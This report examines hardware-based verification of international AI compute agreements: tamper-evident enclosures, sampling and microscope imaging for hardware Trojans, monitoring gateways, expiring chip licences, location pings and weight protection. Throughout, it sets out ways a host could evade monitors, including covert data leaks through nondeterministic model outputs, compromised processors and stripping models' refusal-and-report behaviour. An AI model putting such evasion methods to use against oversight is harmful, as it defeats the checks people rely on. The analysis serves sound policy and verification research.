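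The two countries tested their prototypes in June 2009, in a mock dismantlement in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host, and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The barrier correctly confirmed the material all four times, but some seals peeled off painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff, so some had a chance to take measurements unsupervised. Even so, both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

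Their confidence is weak evidence that the system would catch a cheat, because nobody in the exercise checked the host-supplied equipment. The teams also became friendlier as they worked. A follow-up paper, Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), distinguishes trust, a belief about the other side's intentions, from confidence, which rests on evidence, and notes that inspectors can mistake one for the other. Rival states need equipment that gives them confidence even if they trust each other very little.

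In a later exercise, in December 2010, Norway inspected a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the British hosts had instructions to put security first. The hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the containers were constructed, so the inspectors could not judge how well the seals would work or whether the hosts could fool the detector. The hosts also supplied and operated the equipment, although according to the UK government (2012) they agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection.

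In 2012 the team tested the barrier on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to make it more accurate. It also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check. In 2015, after eight years of work, Norway and the United Kingdom still described the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in practice. A processor that monitors an AI accelerator would have to do far more than this barrier, which answers one question about one container.

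The exercises also left open what researchers call the initialization problem. The barrier could confirm that a container held the declared material, but not that the material came from a real warhead. Similarly, a monitoring device for AI chips that works correctly is still useless if the host has attached it to a decoy or left a second cable unmonitored. This problem should be easier to solve for AI chips than for warheads, because inspectors can often buy the same model of chip on the open market and compare it with the host's.

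### Open designs that everyone can review

One way to build confidence is to publish the design and let both sides search it for flaws. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider existing commercial designs a poor basis for a treaty because chipmakers rush to release products before their competitors, and customers are badly placed to judge security. Aarne and Petrie prefer to build on open projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip, and seL4, a small operating system. These projects have limited funding, which governments could easily increase.

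Small programs are much easier to review than large ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, with hypervisors, which isolate programs running on the same machine. Some open-source hypervisors expose only tens of thousands of lines to attack. Researchers can also prove mathematically that a small program meets its specification, as they did for the seL4 operating system kernel in 2009.

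But reviewers may overlook a carefully disguised weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the NSA weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The DES case is less clear than they suggest. The standard's key was short, but the NSA's unexplained changes to its internal tables turned out to strengthen it against an attack that academics discovered only later. For more than a decade, outside experts could not tell whether the changes had made DES stronger or weaker.

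Aarne and Petrie want designers to justify every choice to the other side. An engineer who insists on an odd component without a good reason would arouse suspicion. They think this matters most for the secure enclosure, because nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier is correct, as they can with a program. They expect the two sides may have to design the enclosure together from scratch.

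They would also publish the rules for overseeing production. Secrecy would do little to protect the system, since the main attackers are the participating states, which would know the rules anyway.

Even a flawless design does not guarantee that the factory followed it.

### Taking some of the finished devices apart

To check the devices, the two sides can make more than they need, install most of them, and take apart the rest, chosen at random. Because the factory does not know which devices the examiners will take apart, it cannot ensure that altered ones escape examination. The inspector can look for circuits that falsify reports, while the host looks for hidden transmitters or a means of sabotage.

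Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. Testers would first feed each sampled device a wide range of inputs to see whether it behaves as expected, and then check that it disables itself when they tamper with it. Finally, they would photograph the chip's circuits in detail. If the examiners sample a share *p* of the devices and an attacker has compromised *n* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

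1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 1,000 compromised devices, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels the formula as the chance that none is sampled, which would be 37%.)

The 63% figure holds only if the examiners recognise every compromised device in the sample. Aarne and Petrie would let examiners limit the most expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, to part of the sample. If the examiners image one sampled device in ten, they are much less likely to find an alteration that shows up only in the images.

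| Compromised devices | Chance if examiners image the whole sample | Chance if they image a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 2,048 | 87% | 19% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Larger samples would be affordable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. If each monitoring device were sealed together with an accelerator at that price, dismantling 1,000 out of a million would cost $30 million, or 0.1% of the price of all the accelerators. If 1,000 of the million devices were compromised, examiners would need to image about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would cost about $90 million.

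Unlike inspections of a data centre, this sampling happens before the host can use the devices, so problems can be found before they cause harm. However, it cannot detect changes made to a device after the draw, so both sides would have to escort the chosen devices to the data centre or ship them in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

The two sides may also argue about what the examiners found. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research group Flashbots, points out that a chip may no longer be able to prove its identity once it has been taken apart. An accused state could then claim that the examiners dismantled a different chip. The two sides could reduce this risk by photographing each chip's unique surface marks beforehand and dismantling it together. The post also suggests adding deliberately altered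 chips to the batch. The two sides could use these to measure how many altered chips the examiners miss, since that number can't be calculated.

### Finding altered circuits with a microscope

To image a chip, technicians remove its layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with details only nanometres across. A laboratory could save time by stripping many copies of the chip, each to a different layer, but this would destroy more chips.

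*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested how well comparing a manufactured chip with its design file reveals hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, and a second team had to find every difference. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations, according to a summary published by the cryptographers' association IACR (2022). A lower number generally means smaller circuits. The researchers considered the results encouraging, but one of them, Steffen Becker, acknowledges in CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that the second team missed some of the changes on the smallest chips. He expects purpose-built microscopes, clean rooms and machine learning to improve detection.

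Leading AI accelerators have much smaller circuits than any of these chips, so the results do not show that imaging would work on an accelerator. A separate monitoring processor is more promising because it does not need to be as fast. Its makers could choose an older generation of chip technology, with larger circuits that are easier to check.

If inspectors sampled and imaged one device in 1,000, and imaging recognised half of the altered devices, they would have a 39% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered devices, compared with 63% if imaging recognised all of them. As with seals, this calculation is too optimistic if the attacker has found a kind of change that the images never show.

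Imaging can show that the factory followed the original layout, but it will not detect a backdoor that was already in that layout. The method therefore also depends on a thorough review of the design.

### Duplicate processors and nested enclosures

States that cannot agree on a single processor could use two. In one of Aarne and Petrie's proposals, each bloc would build a processor to the same specification, and all data would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the monitoring device would lock down. A bloc could still hide a backdoor in its own processor, but using it to falsify a report would make the outputs differ. Countries outside both blocs could also rely on the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

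Whoever controls the part that compares the two outputs controls the result. Aarne and Petrie would protect that part with nested enclosures, each from a different bloc, so that an attacker would have to get through a barrier its own engineers did not design. But each extra enclosure makes cooling and repairs harder, and any repair inside would require opening both blocs' enclosures.

A bloc could also use the locking rule for sabotage, stopping its rival's accelerators by making its own processors give wrong answers. Ordinary faults would stop accelerators too. If each processor gave one wrong output every 50 years, a site with 100,000 devices would have about 11 mismatches a day. If an agreement needs only verification, a mismatch could trigger an inspection and leave the accelerator running.

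Duplication does not help if both processors have the same flaw, which is likely if the mistake is in their shared specification. Aarne and Petrie think duplication could raise the cost of the security measures from, for example, 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price, which they do not consider prohibitive. But their earlier guess about what AI developers would tolerate suggests that 10% would be acceptable only with high-level political support.

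A cheaper alternative is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives each a good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would restrict the builder's access to the chips so that it can't exploit a secret way in. This conflicts with inspection, because the builder would also want to send people to check the enclosures. Its inspectors might have to look without touching and use cameras that the host supplied.

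They reject this approach for the monitoring processor itself. That processor can withhold an accelerator's permission to run, so a deliberate flaw in it would let one bloc restrict the other's accelerators in unexpected ways.

### Watching the production line

Inspectors can also watch the devices being made. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras in each factory, background checks on its staff, and a representative of each major bloc on site at all times. The manufacturing machines could block any different design until the international body overseeing the agreement approved it. A separate organisation would test the processors, and the factory would not know which testing site would receive each batch.

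They would also distribute the finished devices to customers at random, which makes an attack much harder. Suppose a host buys a tenth of all devices and needs 2,048 compromised ones, as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. If it could choose its devices, it would have to compromise only that many, but with random distribution it would have to compromise about 20,480 to receive 2,048. Even if examiners imaged only one device in 10,000, their chance of finding at least one compromised device would rise from 19% to 87%.

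An attacker would therefore have to alter the manufacturing machines unnoticed, steer the altered devices to a testing site it controlled, and hope that none were picked for the final sample. Aarne and Petrie call this extremely difficult, even for a small number of chips. They also propose paying outside groups, including intelligence agencies, to try to compromise the production process. The results would be better evidence of how hard an attack is than their own assessment.

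Their argument assumes that the checks are largely independent, but a government may be able to influence several of them at once. It could pressure a factory's managers and recruit someone at the testing site. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, a specialist named Hicks warns that moving production to the United States would not remove the danger, because spies can operate there too and "there are ways to leverage people". Collusion would be less likely if the rival bloc ran the testing site.

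Inspectors watching the factory would also miss flaws already in the design. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. Chip designers license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other companies, often with little information about their security. A factory that follows the design exactly will reproduce any flaw in those blocks. Factory inspections also come too late for the millions of accelerators already in use.

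Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed checks from design to manufacture and concluded that no single technique gives enough protection. The attacks they consider include malicious blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and chips swapped inside their packages. As Cankaya and colleagues note, nobody can repair any of these after installation. Design review might catch a malicious block but would miss a swapped chip. Imaging could reveal a swapped chip, but only if the sample included it, and pictures of the wiring might not show a chemical change.

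Ilhan and colleagues recommend several overlapping checks, with the strictest reserved for chips where an attack would do the most damage. Under a treaty, the monitoring processors would be an obvious choice for the strictest checks, because checking them is easier than checking every accelerator. Ilhan and colleagues also suggest neutral verification bodies and ways of sharing data privately, since chipmakers are reluctant to reveal how they work.

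### Recording traffic without a jointly trusted processor

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem of proving a processor honest to both sides. Their gateway records all traffic between a data centre and the outside world using several processors, and each state has to trust only some of them. It relies on optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre into two copies. A splitter runs no software, and it lets each side watch the other's processors without being able to interfere. The process has four steps:

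1. The two sides generate random numbers together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them, so neither side can choose the result.
2. A processor called a warden replaces the parts of each message's address and control data that could carry a hidden signal. It uses the joint random numbers where it needs unpredictable values. It also releases messages on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
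3. The inspector's processor computes hashes of the contents and sends them out of the building. A splitter gives the host a copy, which it uses to check that nothing except the hashes is leaving.
4. A processor under the host's control evens out the timing of the hashes, in case the inspector's processor is using it to signal. Through another splitter, the inspector checks that the host has not changed them.

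The inspector can later ask the host for the data behind any hash. If the host has misreported 0.1% of its records, an inspector who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

The gateway cannot block every hidden message. An AI model's answers can vary slightly when the same computation runs twice, so a host could disguise data as ordinary variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak

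200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in about 2.3 days. The leak would shrink towards zero if the host had to run its models so that their answers were exactly repeatable, which some developers have already achieved. Pretending that machines had failed would send data much more slowly, at about 1,000 bits a day.

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete gateway. They think a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is little compared with the cost of a data centre.

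The building would still need physical monitoring, because the gateway covers only the cables connected to it. The host could send data through a hidden radio link or the power lines, or an employee could carry a drive out. The inspector's processor would also be in the host's building, so it would need a tamper-evident enclosure and someone with the right to examine it. The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret training run from leaving the building, but it does not stop the run, so the host could still use the forbidden model inside. Cankaya and colleagues suggest additional taps on the connections between the accelerators to detect the run.

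### Six layers of verification

Since every device has weaknesses, an agreement could use several methods that fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers.

| Layer | How it detects cheating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | The chips sign records of their own work | The inspector may not trust the chipmaker, and hardware flaws are usually permanent |
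| Network taps | Separate devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The best versions require new networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements reveal undeclared work | They leave a wide margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations and receive protection or rewards | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
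| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors can be simpler and more secure than features inside an accelerator, because their designers do not have to trade security for speed. They are also cheaper to replace than accelerators. Replacing four million H100s because of a permanent flaw would cost about $120 billion.

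A complete layer has to establish that the host did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheating host will violate whichever of these conditions the inspectors check least well. If they have a 95% chance of detecting a violation of any of the first three but only a 40% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the host will build a hidden data centre. The inspectors' chance of catching the host is then 40%, and adding another network tap would not raise it.

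Several mediocre layers can together make a good check if they are independent. If each of the six had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, the chance of at least one exposing it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or 88%. But the layers are only partly independent. The three technical layers all depend on equipment in the host's buildings, and a host that intimidates whistleblowers will probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. If the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did whistleblowing and interviews, there would in effect be only three layers, and the chance would fall to 66%. Intelligence is the only layer that can work without the host's cooperation.

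The layers can also strengthen one another, because anyone who helps a host defeat the technical layers might expose the violation, as might anyone who helps train the model. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. If 529 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 41%.

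This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring AI models that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A host could remove this behaviour from its models, but the people who removed it would then know what the host was planning.

States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly quickly, but hosts will probably be able to evade the technical layers of monitoring until researchers make much more progress. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely heavily on people, and nobody can say in advance how likely they are to expose a violation.

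## When a state breaks the rules openly, or one chip is enough

Tamper-evident seals deter a host only if it fears exposure. They are useless against a government that has openly left an agreement, or in a country that admits no inspectors. They also offer little protection against the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device, because finding signs of tampering later does not undo the theft.

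### Leaving the agreement

A device that only measures can support statements about the past. For example, a signed count of last year's training is still good evidence after the inspectors have left. The device gives weaker support to a promise about next year because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a user can stop supplying verified reports at any time. If that happens, the other side can only retaliate.

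Nuclear agreements have the same weakness but leave more time to respond. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. A host with 100,000 chips could match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3 in just over a day, and that used to train Meta's Llama 3 in about nine days. Real training would take longer because the work can't be divided perfectly among chips, but the other side would probably still have weeks rather than years to react.

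The hardware would therefore have to stop the chips by itself. An enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone breaks in helps only if the device also enforces a rule that the host cannot escape without tampering. That rule could be a fixed cap on the size of a training run, or a requirement to keep renewing permission to use the chip. If the device only counts operations, the host can expel the inspectors, ignore the count and train whatever it likes without breaking in.

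### Licences that expire

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design for renewable permission. An "off" command would be unreliable, since the owner could disconnect the chip or shield it from signals, so Petrie's chips stop unless someone keeps authorising them. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

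1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a fresh random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator or a group of states.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
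5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

In the main design, the block stores only the public key that checks signatures, so it holds no secret worth extracting. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to get past most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. If each alteration had a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, 37% of chips would survive 1,000 alterations, but only about one in 22,000 would survive 10,000. This protection is lost if all the blocks share a flaw that the attacker can exploit at once. Petrie therefore recommends putting several block designs in the same chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

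The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, so it could succeed even if an attacker unlocked a few hundred. The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with $1 billion. Petrie treats a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as the "ambitious" case, and reports no tests against either attacker.

How long each licence lasts also matters. Petrie suggests days, so that operators have time to restore a lost connection. But a host that leaves the agreement just after a renewal could keep running its chips until the licences expire. The table shows how much computing a host with 100,000 chips would have left, assuming that the work divides perfectly among them.

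| Licence lasts | Chip-days left | Compared with DeepSeek V3 | Compared with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100,000 | 0.9 runs | 0.1 runs |
| 7 days | 700,000 | 6 runs | 0.8 runs |
| 30 days | 3 million | 26 runs | 3.5 runs |

Weekly licences would therefore not stop a run of DeepSeek's size, though they would stop one several times larger than Llama 3. Petrie's allowance is also measured in operations rather than days, so a host that planned to leave the agreement could use its chips lightly and save up the unused operations, unless designers capped the balance.

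Off-switches built into the chip would take years to reach most data centres. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware version that uses security hardware already in the chips. It would be the fastest to deploy, but a physical attack on a single point might defeat it.

### Chips that no inspector will see

Chips can also leave inspectors' reach long before a treaty breaks down. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, about 220 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. On 3 December 2026, he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026).

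A smuggled chip with an expiring licence would stop working if the licence were not renewed. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew the licence of any chip that is not where its owner registered it. American lawmakers are considering a milder measure that would require checks on where exported chips are.

The leading way to check a chip's location is to ping it. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Adding delays, which CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports as a concern because users might fake a location that way, can only make a chip seem farther away. A chip in Shanghai could not answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away, in under 25 milliseconds, even at the speed of light.

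The signing key is a more serious weakness. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key, after which another device could answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising each GPU by physical characteristics instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests. Those tests say little about how often it would confuse two chips among millions. (Happel also runs TamperSec, the enclosure company.)

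CSET compared ping-based checks with alternatives including video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to mail chips in. It found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, as it required. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Cost matters because the agency that enforces American export controls has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CSIS estimates that a global network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most the price of about 400 H100s.

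Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks no enforcement system could prevent smuggling completely. The checks would establish even less about compliance with a treaty, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. CSIS notes that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. A chip's failure to respond is also weak evidence that it has moved, since some data centres have no internet connection and large operators rarely run all their chips at once.

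The Chip Security Act would make such checks American law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The department could choose from several kinds, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026) quotes this version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and objects that periodic visits need not be random, but disclaims legal expertise.

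On 8 December, the text of the annual defence bill included new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act is one of three chip laws in the text (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). The House could vote within days, but the bill had not yet become law.

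In March, the chipmakers' trade association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The Act would not produce kill switches. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch. The group describes this as a ban on kill switches, but the clause only rules out a requirement.

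### Stealing a model from one device

If a thief has opened one chip in 100,000 to steal a model's weights, an inspector who examines 50 chips has a one in 2,000 chance of picking that chip. Off-switches would not help either, because the thief can run the stolen model on other chips. The hardware therefore has to keep the weights unreadable throughout the attack.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first draft appeared in spring 2026, sets out how AI companies could protect weights from the most capable states. It assumes an OC5 attacker, the top level on RAND's scale, and combines several barriers because any one might fail. Companies would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", inside a network with no outside connections, and run only approved, signed code there. A physical limit on the rate of outgoing data would slow a theft even if the other defences failed. At 32 kilobytes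 a second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take a year. Companies would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

The draft adds shielded racks and tamper-protected accelerators. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

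These measures suit an operator that wants to protect its own model. The operator's chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility, which is reasonable when the thief is a foreign agent or a rogue employee. But if a treaty keeps a dangerous model sealed and the host state wants a copy, the guards and the certifier would answer to that state, so the device itself would have to withstand its attacks.

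Nobody has yet specified what tamper resistance against a state requires. In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module that would store a model and run it inside a sealed boundary. They list specifications for tamper resistance against OC5 (top-tier state) attackers among the work still to be done, because FIPS 140-3 does not explicitly cover attacks by states. Until such specifications exist, a manufacturer can call a module state-proof without passing any agreed test.

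The agenda gives a development time of 18 months to four years, the same range CNAS gave in January 2024. The work would finish between July 2025 and January 2028 if counted from then, or between January 2028 and July 2030 if counted from the agenda's publication. The range deserves little weight as a forecast, because a year after the earliest of these dates, Gekker and colleagues still described tamper resistance against states as an active area of research. They expect the complete module to be several years from production.

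Even a perfect module would not stop an attacker from training another model to imitate the protected one's answers. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem for many uses of AI.

Protecting weights can also conflict with controlling chips. Petrie notes that requesting licences means sending out about 10 kilobytes of data, which may worry the owners of isolated data centres. If 100,000 chips each sent that much once a day, they would send a gigabyte a day in total. Stolen data is easy to hide in random numbers, and at that rate someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three years.

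### The case against disabling hardware

The host loses one accelerator, or perhaps a rack, when an enclosure raises a false alarm, but a failure in a licence system could stop every chip at once. If a site lost contact with the authoriser for longer than its licences lasted, all its accelerators would stop, though Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried drives as emergency backups. If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's signing keys, the chips would never work again. Keeping more copies reduces that danger but makes theft easier, and a thief with the keys could license any chip indefinitely.

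Petrie's remedy for theft is to require several independent parties to approve each licence. This works poorly for a treaty between two rivals. If both must approve, each can shut down the other's chips. If either can approve alone, a host that leaves the agreement can license itself. Other countries would have to hold some of the keys, and both rivals would have to believe those countries could resist pressure.

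A government might reasonably refuse to give anyone else such power over chips that its hospitals, banks and armed forces use. The other side could withhold renewals in a dispute about trade or territory, or a planted flaw could have the same effect while looking like an accidental fault. Aarne and Petrie consider baseline rules that would serve as a fallback and a "bill of rights". These rules could, for instance, let chips go on running existing models while blocking new training. This would reduce the risk to the host, but also how much it would lose by leaving the agreement.

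China has already objected to much less. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. CSIS reports that Nvidia strongly denied having any backdoors. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the three American chip measures, including the Chip Security Act (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

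American allies might object too. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they worry about American control through its software. It also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have given the US government access to encryption keys and which prompted foreign companies to advertise alternatives. In both cases, one government would have held power over everyone else's equipment. A reciprocal system would be fairer, but Washington would have to accept a Chinese veto over American data centres, which seems at least as unlikely as Beijing accepting an American veto over Chinese ones.

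A state that can make its own chips could also produce new ones without the protections, and Aarne and Petrie concede that no mechanism could stop it. Off-switches therefore constrain states that import chips much more than states that make them.

### Retaliation and control of supply

If a host breaks an agreement openly, detection is certain, so deterrence only requires the penalty, *C*, to exceed the gain, *G*. The other side needs no special hardware to impose that penalty. When Gekker and colleagues gathered security priorities from industry and government leaders, deterrence ranked first in importance and the secure weight module ranked eighth. Those leaders were considering the theft and sabotage of AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to leaving a treaty.

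One possible penalty is to stop selling chips to the host. If the host's computing power would otherwise have grown 2.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of Nvidia chips, an effective embargo would leave it with 43% of what it would have had after one year and 19% after two. That would be a serious disadvantage in a long competition, but it would not interrupt a training run of a few weeks on chips the host already owned.

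Buyers also evade embargoes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted Nvidia chips that probably reached China through university purchases and Southeast Asian intermediaries. In November the Commerce Department tried to close some of the gaps with a rule restricting sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

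These controls are in some tension with a future treaty, because a supplier can threaten to cut off only what it still sells. The defence bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld. A ban might slow China's progress, but while it lasted the United States could not use those sales to reward compliance or punish a violation.

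For an agreement in the next few years, retaliation and supply control are still more realistic than off-switches, because governments can use them without new chips or a rival's consent. But these measures are much better at punishing a withdrawal than at preventing what the host does in its first month outside the agreement. If that month is decisive, existing hardware provides no good way to stop the host.

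### When a chip register would become unnecessary

Both punishing violators and inspecting chips at random require a record of who owns which chip. Aarne and Petrie consider whether better devices could make this register unnecessary. They conclude that all of the following would have to be true:

- Every device is perfectly tamper-proof and disables itself beyond repair if anyone tampers with it. Otherwise random inspections are still necessary.
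- The devices can block every violation. Otherwise some violations have to be deterred by punishment, and the other side must know which state controls the chips involved.
- Nobody is worried about chips without the devices. Otherwise inspectors have to check that a host is not collecting them in a secret data centre.

They think this might happen eventually, but probably not by the time states first rely on such devices. The last condition may take longest to meet, because millions of unprotected chips already exist. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based largely on chipmakers' records, followed by fitting protection to some of the older chips. Those records show where a chip was first sold, so the 450,000 or so that smugglers took to China would be missing from the Chinese part of the census unless China chose to declare them.
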